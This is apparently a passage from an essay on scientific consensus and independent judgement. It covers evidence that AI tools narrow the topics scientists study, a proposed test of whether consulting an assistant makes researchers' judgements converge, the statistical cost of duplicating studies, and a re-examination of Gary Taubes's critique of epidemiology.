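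Some evidence also suggests that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Much of that work used older kinds of machine learning, not chat assistants. The narrowing could also come from the availability of data, since AI is easiest to use where a lot of data already exists, and researchers would gather there even without a program's advice.

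Neither study observed researchers changing their minds after asking an assistant. This would be easy to test directly by having researchers record their judgement of a paper or proposal before and after consulting one. If their judgements became much more alike but hardly more accurate, the group would have lost independent evidence for little benefit. Until someone runs this test, a panel can protect itself by collecting its members' opinions before anyone consults the assistant.

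### What independence costs

Independent judgement means that several people do the same work. If each study is right 60% of the time, going from one study to eleven raises the accuracy of the majority by 15 percentage points, and another fourteen studies add only nine more. This duplication may be worthwhile if hundreds of researchers or millions of patients depend on the answer, but even a second study may be a waste if nobody uses the claim. *Tools for deferring gracefully* makes the same point about individuals, who can investigate only a few questions properly and must defer on the rest.

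In a long sequence, the people who follow their own signals make almost all the mistakes. A field that wants such people has to employ some who will spend years on ideas that turn out to be wrong, and it can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

Dissenters who are wrong can do harm outside their field too. In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes argued in *Science* that much of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, was too weak to detect the small risks it reported. Other papers have cited his article more than a thousand times. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* re-examined 53 of the links he had discussed between habits or exposures and disease. About a quarter of those he presented as doubtful are now widely accepted as causal, including the links between alcohol and breast cancer, radon gas in homes and lung cancer, and tanning devices and melanoma. He was right to be wary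 of many of the others, but a reader who dismissed the whole list would have ignored real dangers.

Even a correct consensus will have sincere opponents with real evidence. If each researcher's evidence points the right way 60% of the time, 40% of researchers will have contrary evidence when the accepted view is correct, and 60% will when it is wrong. One dissenter whose evidence is no better than anyone else's should therefore shift her colleagues' opinion only a little. They learn far more from asking what she found and whether anyone else has looked than from the fact that she disagrees.
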